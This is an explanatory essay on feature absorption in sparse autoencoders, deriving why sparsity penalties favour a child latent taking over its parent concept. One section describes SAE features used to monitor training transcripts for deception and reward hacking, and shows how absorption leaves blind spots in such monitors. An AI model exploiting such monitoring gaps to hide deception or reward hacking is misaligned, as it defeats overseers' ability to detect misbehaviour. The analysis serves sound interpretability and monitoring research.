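# Why sparsity penalties reward absorbing parent concepts into child latents

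## Sparse autoencoders, nested concepts and absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. One unit of the SAE might respond to Arabic script, another to tokens (words or word fragments) that begin with the letter S. This method can go wrong when one concept contains another. An SAE may have a unit for "starts with S" and a unit for the word "short", and the first unit may stay off whenever the second is on, even though "short" starts with S. In *A is for Absorption* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this fault feature absorption and traced it to the part of the training objective that rewards using few units at a time.

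### Activations as sums of directions

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 and 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. A single entry often has no clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions, which are fixed patterns across all the entries, are often easier to interpret. A good deal of evidence suggests that models represent a concept by adding its direction to the activation vector, in larger amounts when the concept is more strongly present. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, the vector for the token "short" is roughly the sum of some amount of a "starts with S" direction, some amount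 of a direction for the word itself, and directions for whatever else the model represents about the token.

"Feature" here means one of these true directions in the data. Earlier papers also used the word for the autoencoder's units, which Chanin and colleagues call latents to keep the two apart. The distinction is useful because in absorption the latents do not match the features.

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more if they may overlap a little. Models appear to use this extra room, an arrangement called superposition. The post *how much superposition is there* measures crowding by finding each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other direction (0 at a right angle, 1 along the same line) and averaging the results. By that measure, 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions are less crowded than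 100,000 in 768. Real features are not random, and Bricken and colleagues found related ones bunched together, but there is clearly a lot of space.

Because of this overlap, reading off one feature also picks up a bit of every other active feature. This interference stays small as long as only a few features are active on any one token. Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features from the vector, since without it far too many combinations of features would fit.

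### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE attempts that backwards step. In the notation that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an activation vector a passes through two stages:

f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each row of W_enc is the direction for one latent. The encoder subtracts a constant offset b_dec from the input, takes the dot product with the latent's row, and adds that latent's bias from b_enc. The ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. A latent fires when the result is positive, which means it fires for every input on one side of a flat boundary through activation space.

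The second line is the decoder. W_dec has one column per latent, which is also a direction, and the reconstruction â is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus the offset. Every latent therefore has an encoder direction, which governs when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ, and absorption depends on this.

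There are usually more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries (a dictionary is the full set of decoder directions) of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises a loss of the form

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

where the squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction and S, with weight λ, penalises codes that use too much activation or too many latents.

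The classic choice for S is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations. An L0 penalty counts the active latents, so a latent adds the same amount to the penalty whether it fires weakly or strongly. (L0 also refers to the average number of latents active per token, so an SAE with an L0 of 59 has 59 active on an average token.) TopK SAEs have no penalty term. They keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a whole batch, so some inputs may use more than k latents and others fewer. JumpReLU replaces the ReLU with a function that outputs zero up to a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

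### Parent and child, and two ways to encode them

Some features are nested. Chanin and colleagues call one feature the parent and another its child if the parent is active whenever the child is. For example, "golden retriever" implies "dog", which implies "animal", and "short" implies "starts with S". The reverse doesn't hold, since many tokens start with S without being "short". Without such tokens, parent and child would always appear together, and we couldn't tell from any amount of data whether they were two directions or one.

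Now give an SAE two latents for such a pair. The obvious dictionary has one latent per feature, and both fire on "short". This is the separate code. The alternative, the absorbed code, has different contents:

| Code | Latent | Encoder: fires on | Decoder: writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Separate | 2 | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed | 1 | "starts with S" and not "short" | "starts with S" |
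| Absorbed | 2 | "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |

A linear encoder can handle "and not" by subtraction. Let p be the parent direction and c the child direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore the biases and everything else about the token, a token like "snake" has the activation vector p, and "short" has p + c.

In the separate code, the encoder and decoder both use the directions p and c. "Snake" produces activations of 1 and 0, "short" produces 1 and 1, and the decoder rebuilds both vectors exactly.

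In the absorbed code, the parent's latent has the encoder direction p − c. Its dot product with p is 1, so it fires on "snake" as before. Its dot product with p + c is 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't fire on "short". The child's latent still has encoder direction c and an activation of 1 on "short", but its decoder direction is p + c, so it rebuilds the whole vector by itself.

Both codes have zero squared error, so the reconstruction term favors neither. The separate code uses two active latents for "short" and the absorbed code uses one, which affects only the sparsity term.

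Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty without hurting reconstruction because the child never appears without the parent. If it did, the absorbed code would output p + c when the data contained only c, and the loss would go up.

Strict implication is an idealisation, at least for spelling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 7,067 latents that carried a first letter's direction in place of that letter's main latent, in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. About half the tokens on which these latents fired did not start with the letter. One latent that took over many S tokens responded to the sequence "st" anywhere, so it fired on both "stasis" and "isStatic". The concepts "starts with S" and "contains 'st'" overlap, but neither contains the other, and on the shared tokens only the more specific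 latent fires. Nested features are the easiest case of the problem to analyse, but perhaps not the most common one in a real dictionary.

### Absorption and ordinary splitting

Absorption resembles feature splitting, a less harmful phenomenon that Bricken and colleagues had identified and named earlier. When they enlarged a dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096 and then to 16,384, the number of latents for base64 strings (binary data written out as text) went from one to three to many more. Chanin and colleagues found a simple example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with one latent for tokens that start with lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". This split is harmless because both labels are accurate, and someone who wants "starts with L" in either case can combine the two latents.

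In absorption, a latent for the general concept still appears to exist. It fires on most tokens that start with S, so "starts with S" is the natural label, but it fails to fire on some tokens that fit the label. On those tokens, latents like the one for "short" also encode the first letter, though their labels don't indicate this.

Zhang and colleagues define splitting and absorption in terms of sets of inputs. A latent splits when several narrower latents, which hardly overlap, jointly cover the inputs on which it used to fire. Absorption occurs when the parent's latent does not fire on some part of the child's set. Taken strictly, these definitions overlap. "Starts with S but is not short" and "short" are disjoint and together make up "starts with S", so the absorbed code also counts as a split. This fits Chanin and colleagues' description of absorption as a problematic form of splitting.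 It is problematic because a person looking at one of the pieces would mistake it for the whole.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "feature absorption" in a different sense, for a parent and its children collapsing into one shared direction, as when apple, banana and pear lose their separate latents and all end up under a single fruit latent. The relevant sense here is that of Chanin and colleagues, in which the child keeps its latent and the parent's latent fails to fire on some inputs where the parent concept is present.

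### Why a silent parent latent matters

Holes do the most damage when someone uses the latent as a detector. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for a specific feature as one use of a good decomposition, and developers now do some of this. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 experimenting with SAE features, among other methods, as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company also used an automated pipeline to sample training transcripts and monitor them with SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward).

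Suppose a latent tracks deception in general, and one kind of deception is common enough to have its own latent. In an absorbed code, the general latent does not fire on that kind. People usually label a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly, but this would not reveal the gap, because all of those inputs would be real cases of deception. Absorption lowers the latent's recall, the share of true cases on which it fires, but not its precision, the share of its firings that are correct. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a small example in which a general latent fires on 7 of 10 true cases, so its recall is 70 per cent. If other latents cover the remaining three, the absorption score is 30 per cent. The reconstruction still contains the concept in those three cases, but a monitor that watches only the general latent misses them.

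*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) advises developers never to gate an automated action directly on a raw SAE activation "or its absence". Its reasons are broader than absorption and mostly concern latents that correlate with a concept but lack the expected causal link to it. Absorption is a separate reason not to trust the absence of an activation.

### Why study it with planted features

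When a latent in an SAE trained on a language model fails to fire where expected, absorption is only one possible explanation. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the latents for B missed a number of Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". A separate classifier could still detect the letter in 84 of the missed verbs, but other latents had absorbed only one of them. Zhang and colleagues think the model encodes the first letter of those words weakly. The human label may also be slightly wrong. In the same study, the latent that best covered a letter usually responded to something closer to "this letter near the start of the token". An SAE with too few latents will also blend correlated features, a different fault that researchers call hedging.

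All of these are hard to separate because we don't know a language model's true features and so can't check an SAE's latents against them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give this as a main obstacle to improving SAEs.

With planted features, the experimenter picks the directions, sets how often each is active, and sums the active ones to make artificial activation vectors. To nest the features, *SynthSAEBench* adds a rule that sets the child's coefficient to zero whenever the parent is inactive. The experimenter can switch this rule on or off without changing the directions or firing rates, to test whether nesting causes absorption or merely accompanies it.

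Planted data cannot show how common absorption is in language models, and a remedy that works on planted data may still fail on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat such data only as a lower-bound test. If an SAE fails when every concept is a direction by construction, it is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where that is only a hypothesis. One parent and one child are enough for the narrower question of what causes absorption. Since p and c are known, we can write down both codes before training and calculate which has the lower loss.

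## Comparing the two codes under an L1 penalty

The average L1 penalty for the separate and absorbed codes depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Let p₁₁ be the probability that parent and child are both present, and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone. The child never appears alone. Inputs with neither feature activate neither latent, so they add nothing to the penalty. The running example uses p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, so the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. Chanin and colleagues used the same rates in a small experiment with planted features. As before, p and c without subscripts are the parent and child directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1.

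### Sliding from one code to the other

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for such a pair. They don't compare only the two end points. They connect them with a continuous family of codes, indexed by the absorption fraction δ, which is the share of the parent direction that the child's latent carries:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
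| Parent's | p − δc | p |
| Child's | c | c + δp |

Setting δ to 0 gives the separate code, and setting it to 1 gives the absorbed code. The proof leaves out the bias terms and assumes that the SAE's other latents handle the other features perfectly, so only these two latents matter.

When the input is p, the parent latent's activation is (p − δc)·p = 1 and the child latent's is c·p = 0. The output is p, which is correct for any δ.

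When the input is p + c, the parent's latent has activation (p − δc)·(p + c) = 1 − δ and the child's has activation 1. The output is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c,

which is again correct for any δ. At δ = 0.4, for instance, the parent's latent supplies 0.6 of the parent direction and the child's latent supplies the other 0.4 along with the child direction.

When neither feature is present, both activations and the output are zero. The remaining possibility, c without p, never occurs. So the squared error is zero along the whole family, and only the penalty changes. An input with the parent alone costs 1 and an input with both costs 2 − δ, which gives an expected L1 of

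p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

In the running example, this falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. The slope is −p₁₁ throughout, so equal steps towards absorption lower the loss by equal amounts. The saving is larger when the child occurs more often, but the parent's frequency on its own doesn't affect the slope.

The argument has two gaps. First, it covers only one path through the space of possible SAEs, and a code off that path might have an even lower L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this limit by making their conclusion conditional on the SAE's weights taking these forms. Second, the length of the child's decoder direction, c + δp, is √(1 + δ²), which grows from 1 to 1.414 as δ goes from 0 to 1, while the parent's decoder direction keeps its length of 1.

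### Holding the decoder to length 1

Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the output unchanged but halves its L1 penalty. If nothing limits the decoder's length, any code, including the separate code, can bring its penalty as close to zero as you like, so comparing the two codes' penalties is meaningless. The usual remedy is to rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, explaining that the SAE could otherwise get around the penalty by pairing small activations with large decoder weights.

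We therefore need to redo the calculation with a unit-norm decoder. The child's decoder direction becomes (c + δp)/√(1 + δ²). To write the same vector as before, the child's latent now needs an activation of √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, which a longer encoder direction can provide. The parent's latent is unchanged. An input with both features now costs

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²).

| δ | Cost with both present, decoder free | Cost with both present, unit-norm decoder | Expected L1, unit-norm decoder |
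|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.781 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.618 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 0.271 |

The expected penalty now falls from 0.300 to 0.271, a saving of 0.029 compared with 0.05 in the original proof. About two fifths of that 0.05 came from the longer decoder. The rest is a real saving, so the conclusion of Chanin and colleagues still holds.

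The slope of the curve, per input with both features, is still −1 at δ = 0 but now flattens to −0.29 at δ = 1, so the first half of the move towards absorption brings about 65 per cent of the saving. An L1 penalty with a unit-norm decoder therefore favours further absorption most strongly when the code is nearly separate, and less strongly when it is already mostly absorbed.

The numbers are the same if decoder directions can have any length but the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. A commenter on the post about composed features compares two dictionaries whose weights have the same size and finds total activations in the ratio of 2 to √2, the same ratio as between the two ends of the table. The comparison depends on something stopping the SAE from shrinking its activations by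 lengthening its decoder directions.

### Why one latent per input is cheapest

The number 1.414 is also the length of the vector p + c, and this is not a coincidence. Suppose an SAE reproduces an input x exactly, as a sum of unit-length decoder directions with activations f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their lengths added together. Each term's length here is just its activation, so

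f₁ + f₂ + … ≥ ‖x‖.

The L1 cost of an exact code is at least the length of the input. The two are equal only if every active decoder direction points the same way as x, which in practice means that a single latent points at the whole input. Any code that builds x from differently angled pieces costs more. (If the SAE has a decoder offset, x here means the input minus that offset.)

This closes the first gap in the proof. In the running example, an input with the parent alone has length 1 and an input with both parent and child has length √2, so no exact code can have an expected L1 below 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271. The absorbed code reaches this minimum, so no other exact code can improve on it, even with a larger dictionary.

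The inequality does not involve features. An L1 penalty on a unit-norm dictionary favours one latent for each recurring input, which gives one latent per feature only when recurring inputs and features coincide. They are often close. If most inputs contained a single feature, latents that pointed at inputs would also point at features, and this is a large part of why L1 training finds sensible directions.

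The difference between the two codes' L1 penalties grows with the number of features that occur together. An input with k features at right angles, each of strength 1, has a penalty of k in a separate code and √k with a dedicated latent. For the chain from "golden retriever" to "dog" to "animal", the penalty on every golden retriever is 3 in the separate code and about 1.73 with a single latent for all three concepts.

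Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, made the basic argument before anyone had named absorption. He considered two features that often occur together but can each appear alone, and argued that an SAE would reduce its sparsity penalty by giving the combination its own latent. The latents for the two individual features would then need encoders that switch them off whenever both features are present, much like the p − c encoder of the absorbed code. Till suggested that this explains why larger dictionaries split features, for example by replacing a latent for "the" in mathematical text with separate latents for "the" in topology and in complex analysis.

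A commenter on Till's post argued that with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could reconstruct every input perfectly using one active latent per input, but the result would be useless because it would discard all the structure in the data. A reply expressed doubt that a one-layer encoder could keep each latent from firing on similar inputs. It can if the planted features are either fully on or fully off. One way is to give the latent for a combination of k features an encoder weight of +1 on each of those features, −1 on every other feature, and a bias of −(k − 1). The weighted sum plus the bias is then 1 for exactly that combination and zero or less for any other. The obstacle in this setting is the number of latents, since twenty such features have 1,048,575 non-empty combinations.

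### What nesting adds

Even if L1 favours combinations in general, parents and children are a special case because a nested pair needs no additional latents.

Two features that occur independently produce three kinds of non-empty input: p, c and p + c. Matching each with its own latent takes three latents. An SAE with only two can't do this, and an SAE with a third could often use it better elsewhere. A nested pair produces only p and p + c, which two latents can match, so the absorbed code needs no more latents than the separate one.

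When a combination does need an additional latent, it competes with other features for that latent. In Till's example, an SAE with three latents can represent features 1, 2 and 3, or it can leave out feature 3 and represent features 1 and 2 and their combination. Suppose feature 3 always appears alone. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, representing the combination gives a lower loss only if it occurs more than 16 times as often as feature 3. With λ = 0.01, it must occur about 170 times as often. (These figures allow for the shrinkage effect described below.) A smaller λ therefore helps keep unrelated combinations from displacing rare features, as Till noted, though he doubted that any value would do so and still give sparse codes. A smaller λ doesn't prevent absorption in a nested pair, because both codes reconstruct the input equally well and any positive λ gives the absorbing code a lower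 loss.

This depends on the child never appearing alone, so what if it sometimes does? Call the probability of that p₀₁. The partly absorbed code then outputs c + δp when the input is only c, a squared error of δ². For small δ, this error is tiny compared with the saving on inputs that have both features, which grows in proportion to δ itself. A little absorption therefore always lowers the loss. With the parent's decoder direction fixed at p, the best value is approximately

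δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁ + λp₁₁).

If the child appears without its parent in one of every twenty appearances and λ is 0.02, this comes to about 0.16. It approaches 0 as λ shrinks and 1 as p₀₁ shrinks. Strict implication is thus one end of a continuum, and loosely nested concepts like those Zhang and colleagues found in spelling data should show partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues saw a weak form of the pattern when they trained an SAE on a child that sometimes appeared without its parent.

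Real features also vary in strength. Suppose the input is ap + bc, with the parent at strength a and the child at strength b. The joint direction, halfway between p and c, matches the input only when a and b are equal. But the family of partly absorbed codes still works. The parent's latent has activation a − δb, the child's has b√(1 + δ²), and the output is exact as long as a is at least δb. The cost is

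a + b(√(1 + δ²) − δ),

which falls as δ rises. Absorption can therefore increase at no cost to reconstruction until δ equals the smallest ratio of parent strength to child strength in the data. If that ratio runs from 0.8 to 1.2, the child's latent can take over 0.8 of the parent direction, and the parent's latent fires weakly to supply whatever is missing. Someone looking at this SAE would find a parent latent that is faint on children instead of silent. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption and found it in trained SAEs whose parent feature varied in strength.

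### Activation shrinkage

So far the codes with fixed strengths and strict nesting have reconstructed every input exactly. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty does not quite do this, because it can lower its loss by making every activation slightly too small. When the shortfall is small, the squared error it adds is smaller than the reduction in the penalty, which is proportional to the shortfall. This well-known side effect of L1 training is called activation shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presents a method that separates the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire, in order to remove it.

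Shrinkage might in principle change which code wins, so it needs checking. Take one latent that points exactly at an input of length ℓ. With activation f, the loss is (ℓ − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = ℓ − λ/2, where the loss is

λℓ − λ²/4.

Every latent falls short by the same λ/2, whatever the length of the input, and each such shortfall takes λ²/4 off the loss.

On an input with both features, the separate code has two latents at right angles, each with ℓ = 1, and its total loss is 2λ − λ²/2. The absorbed code has one latent with ℓ = √2 and a loss of √2λ − λ²/4. The absorbed code is ahead by

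(2 − √2)λ − λ²/4.

The first term is the gap between 2 and 1.414 from before. The second is there because the separate code has two latents to shrink and so takes the discount twice. It is never enough to reverse the result:

| λ | Loss of the separate code | Loss of the absorbed code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.139 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.645 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.164 | 0.336 |
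| 1.9 | 1.995 | 1.785 | 0.210 |

These losses are for a single input that has both features. On inputs with only the parent, both codes have a loss of λ − λ²/4, so the expected difference in loss is the last column times p₁₁.

At λ = 2, the shrinkage equals the full length of a unit feature, and the separate code outputs nothing. Below that, the difference is positive, so the absorbed code does better at every penalty weight at which the SAE would encode each feature on its own. Between λ = 2 and λ = 2.83, the joint direction is still worth encoding, although neither feature is on its own.

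The absorbed code is also more accurate once the L1 penalty shrinks the activations. Its squared error on inputs with both features is λ²/4, compared with λ²/2 for the separate code. Someone choosing between two SAEs by reconstruction error at the same λ would therefore pick the absorbed one.

Shrinkage also explains how absorption can start. Suppose training has reached the separate code. On an input with both features, each activation is λ/2 too small, so the output has slightly too little of both p and c. Gradient descent adjusts the decoder direction of every active latent to reduce this error, which tilts the child's decoder direction towards p. Nothing reverses the tilt, because the child's latent never fires on an input where additional p would be wrong. As the child's latent supplies more of p, the parent's latent can supply less, which lowers the penalty, and the process continues.

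The same error also tilts the parent's decoder direction towards c. But the parent's latent also fires on inputs without the child, where any c in the output is a mistake. In the running example, these inputs are four times as common as inputs with both features, and they limit the tilt to about λ/8. They cause the asymmetry between parent and child. The separate code isn't a stable solution under an L1 penalty, even for an SAE that starts with it.

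Removing shrinkage would not remove the incentive, though. Exact codes have no shrinkage by definition, and they already cost 2 and 1.414.

### The two-feature theorem

The calculation above compares only two dictionaries. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a stronger result, a theorem that identifies the best of all possible two-latent dictionaries with shrinkage included. The paper credits the theorem to MAIS (Math for AI Safety), a public collection of open problems and research agendas that the mathematician Lionel Levine released in 2026. For two nested features, the optimal dictionary has one latent along the parent direction, one along the joint direction, and none along the child direction.

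The theorem concerns what Plascencia calls the exact-coding objective, which has no encoder. The activations for each input are the ones that minimise the loss, and the dictionary's score is its average loss with those activations.

When both features have a fixed strength of 1, the length bound gives a short proof. Suppose a code's output has length r. Its L1 cost is at least r, and its squared error is at least (‖x‖ − r)², since an output of the wrong length can't be any closer to x than that. The loss on x is therefore at least (‖x‖ − r)² + λr, and the smallest value this can take is λ‖x‖ − λ²/4. Reaching it requires a latent that points exactly at x. There are two kinds of non-empty input, p and p + c, and two latents. One latent on each reaches the minimum for both at once, and for λ below 2 no other pair of directions does. (Plascencia's version of the objective halves the squared error,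 which moves the cutoff from 2 to 1 and leaves the result unchanged.)

An SAE has to compute its activations with an encoder, which is more restrictive than exact coding, but the restriction makes no difference in this small case. The encoder directions (1 − λ/2)(p − c) for the parent's latent and (√2 − λ/2)c for the child's give the optimal activations on every input, without biases. The absorbed code is therefore also the best that a two-latent ReLU SAE can achieve on this data.

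The theorem describes the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. The predicted merging did not appear in an experiment with 256 planted features, and Plascencia therefore warns against applying the theorem to trained SAEs without further argument.

The general case is open, and Levine (2026) poses it as a problem for mathematicians in his survey *Math for AI Safety*. Suppose a unit-norm dictionary is fitted with an L1 penalty to noisy sums of many features that tend to occur together. When does every optimal dictionary recover the true directions, and when does it merge features that co-occur? Levine asks for an answer in terms of the overlap between directions, the sparsity of the features, the amount of data and the correlation between the features' appearances. Older theorems on dictionary learning guarantee a unique dictionary, up to the order and scale of the directions,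 but they require the combinations of active features to be well spread out. Levine points out that features in a network violate this condition because they co-occur. A nested pair violates it about as badly as two distinguishable features can, since the child never appears without the parent.

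## Comparing the two codes under L0 penalties and fixed budgets

An L0 penalty adds the same price, λ, for every active latent, so we can compare the codes by counting. They differ only on inputs with both features, where the separate code uses two latents and the absorbed code uses one. At the rates of the running example, the average counts are:

separate code: 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30

absorbed code: p₁₁ + p₁₀ = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

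Every non-empty input needs at least one active latent, so no exact code can go below 0.25, and the absorbed code is again the best possible. Lengthening a decoder direction doesn't change the number of active latents, so this comparison doesn't need the unit-norm rule.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, partly to avoid two defects of L1, shrinkage and the decoder-length loophole. The L0 penalty removes both defects but not the incentive to absorb. In the running example, absorption cuts the L0 penalty by 17 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the L1 penalty with a unit-norm decoder.

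### A step instead of a slope

The two penalties differ more between the end points. The L1 penalty falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. An L0 penalty counts the parent's latent as active until its activation, 1 − δ, reaches zero, so a code with δ = 0.9 receives the same L0 penalty as the separate code.

Some penalties lie in between. Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, which Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe, multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction and then by 4, and applies the tanh function, which rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. The result is a smoothed count. Here is what an input with both features costs under each penalty, before multiplying by λ:

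| δ | L1, unit-norm decoder | Tanh | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.78 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |

An SAE halfway to absorption has achieved about 65 per cent of the total reduction in the L1 penalty, less than 4 per cent of the reduction in the tanh penalty and none of the reduction in the L0 penalty.

The separate code is unstable under L1 because a slight move towards absorption lowers the loss, and gradient descent follows that slope. Under L0, with features of fixed strength, the same move leaves the loss unchanged, so an SAE that started at the separate code would stay there, even though another code has a lower loss. Real training starts from random weights, so this doesn't tell us which code an SAE will find.

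### What counts as off in a JumpReLU SAE

The threshold in a JumpReLU SAE lets the parent's latent go silent before δ reaches 1. Suppose it does so while the child's latent carries a share δ of the parent direction. The output then lacks (1 − δ)p, which adds (1 − δ)² to the squared error and saves λ. Silence is cheaper once

δ > 1 − √λ.

With λ = 0.04, switching off the parent's latent lowers the loss once the child's latent carries more than 80 per cent of the parent direction. The child's latent is then the only one active on these inputs, and reducing the reconstruction error (1 − δ)² pushes δ towards 1.

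Training sets the threshold by a similar comparison. The loss jumps at the threshold and is flat on either side, so it has no useful derivative, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from inputs that land close to the threshold. The threshold rises if firing on those inputs reduces the squared error by less than λ on average, and falls if firing reduces it by more. A latent that supplies a missing amount z removes z² of error, so its threshold should settle near √λ, or 0.2 in this example.

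In their recipe, the L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds. Only reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder weights, so no sparsity gradient rotates the parent's encoder from p towards p − c. Conerly and colleagues instead let gradients pass through the jump to all of the SAE's parameters, and their tanh penalty also has a nonzero slope. That slope is tiny when the parent's latent fires at full strength and roughly 300 times steeper at an activation of 0.25, so most of the pressure comes late in the process.

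SAEs are also easier to train with the newer recipe. In the experiments with planted features described in the post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the original version never worked and the newer one did. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) applied the newer recipe to 50 planted features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAEs settled near 11 active latents over a wide range of penalty weights. Those features were correlated, but none was built as the parent or child of another. When features are strictly nested, an SAE can reconstruct everything with fewer latents than active features, so there is less reason to expect it to settle at the true number.

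### When varying strengths cancel the gain

Now suppose the parent's strength varies across inputs, so that an input with both features is ap + c, where a has mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The separate code is still exact, because each latent's activation can match the strength of its own feature. A fully absorbed code uses one latent for the whole input, and that latent can produce only multiples of a single direction.

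The best choice is close to the joint direction. When a differs from 1, the input moves by (a − 1)p. Half of the squared length of that movement lies along the joint direction, and the latent's activation can follow it. The other half is at right angles and is lost. The average squared error is therefore about σ²/2 per input with both features. (The exact minimum, 1 + σ²/2 − √(1 + σ⁴/4), is slightly smaller.) Full absorption saves λ on the same inputs, so it beats the separate code only if

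λ > σ²/2.

The break-even penalty is 0.005 for σ = 0.1 and about 0.12 for σ = 0.5. It doesn't depend on the child's frequency, which multiplies both the saving and the error. If the child's encoder doesn't respond to the parent, as in the simple codes above, the child's activation can't vary with a, and the error is the full σ².

The error depends on the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's. If that ratio is constant wherever the child is present, one direction fits every such input and the error vanishes. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) assumes this in its proof that absorption lowers an L1 penalty. This assumption favours absorption and may not hold. A word either starts with S or doesn't, but a model need not represent "starts with S" in fixed proportion to the word's own direction.

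Absorption can still occur when λ is below σ²/2. That value is the break-even point for silencing the parent's latent on every child, but the SAE can instead silence it on only some of them. For example, let a be spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, so that σ²/2 is about 0.0067, and let λ be 0.0025. Suppose the child's latent has decoder direction c + 0.85p, and the parent's latent has encoder direction p − 0.85c and a threshold of 0.05. On an input with both features, the parent's latent receives a − 0.85, so it fires only if a exceeds 0.9 and is silent on a quarter of the children. The error on those inputs is at most 0.05² = 0.0025 and averages a third of that, which is less than the λ saved. On the other three quarters, the code is exact and incurs the same penalty as the separate code.

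As λ rises, the same construction turns off the parent's latent on more children, from half of them at λ = 0.01 to all of them at λ = 0.04. When strengths have a clear lower limit, as they do here, any positive penalty favours some absorption. Because the parent's strength varies, its latent stops firing on the children where the parent is weakest, rather than on all of them together.

Chanin and colleagues saw a related pattern in their L1 experiment on partial absorption, in which the parent's strength had a variance of 0.1. With the child at strength 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent had strength 1, at 0.12 when it had strength 0.9, and not at all at 0.75. An activation of 0.12 adds little to an L1 penalty, but it adds the full λ to an L0 penalty while reducing squared error by only about 0.014. At any λ above that, leaving the latent off would lower the total loss,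 so weak activations that persist under L1 tend to disappear under L0.

When strengths vary, reconstruction error alone can also move a JumpReLU SAE from the separate code to the absorbed one, even though the separate code was stable when strengths were fixed. If the parent is sometimes so weak that its latent stays below the threshold, the child's latent fires alone on those inputs. The leftover error points along p, so gradient descent tilts the child's decoder towards p. The output then contains too much of p on inputs where both latents fire, and gradient descent corrects this by making the parent's encoder subtract some of c.

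### A budget in place of a price

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so using fewer latents doesn't lower their loss directly. It can still improve reconstruction when an input contains more active features than the SAE has slots, because the SAE must then leave something out. An absorbed code represents parent and child with one slot instead of two, so the SAE can use the other slot for a feature it would have dropped. This reduces the reconstruction loss by the square of that feature's strength. If the SAE already has slots to spare, the freed slot doesn't reduce the loss.

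Chanin and colleagues tested this with 12 planted features at right angles, each of strength 1, and a BatchTopK SAE. The parent was present in 40 per cent of inputs. The child was present in 60 per cent of those and never elsewhere. The other ten features each had a probability of 0.15. The average number of active latents needed for an exact reconstruction is:

separate code: 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14

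absorbed code: 0.40 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.90

The budget was k = 2, which lies between the average numbers of active latents in the two codes. BatchTopK spreads its budget over a whole batch, so only the average matters, at least in a large batch. The separate code has to drop at least 0.14 features per input on average, and each dropped feature adds 1 to the squared error. The absorbed code fits within the budget and has zero error. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern in the parent and child latents.

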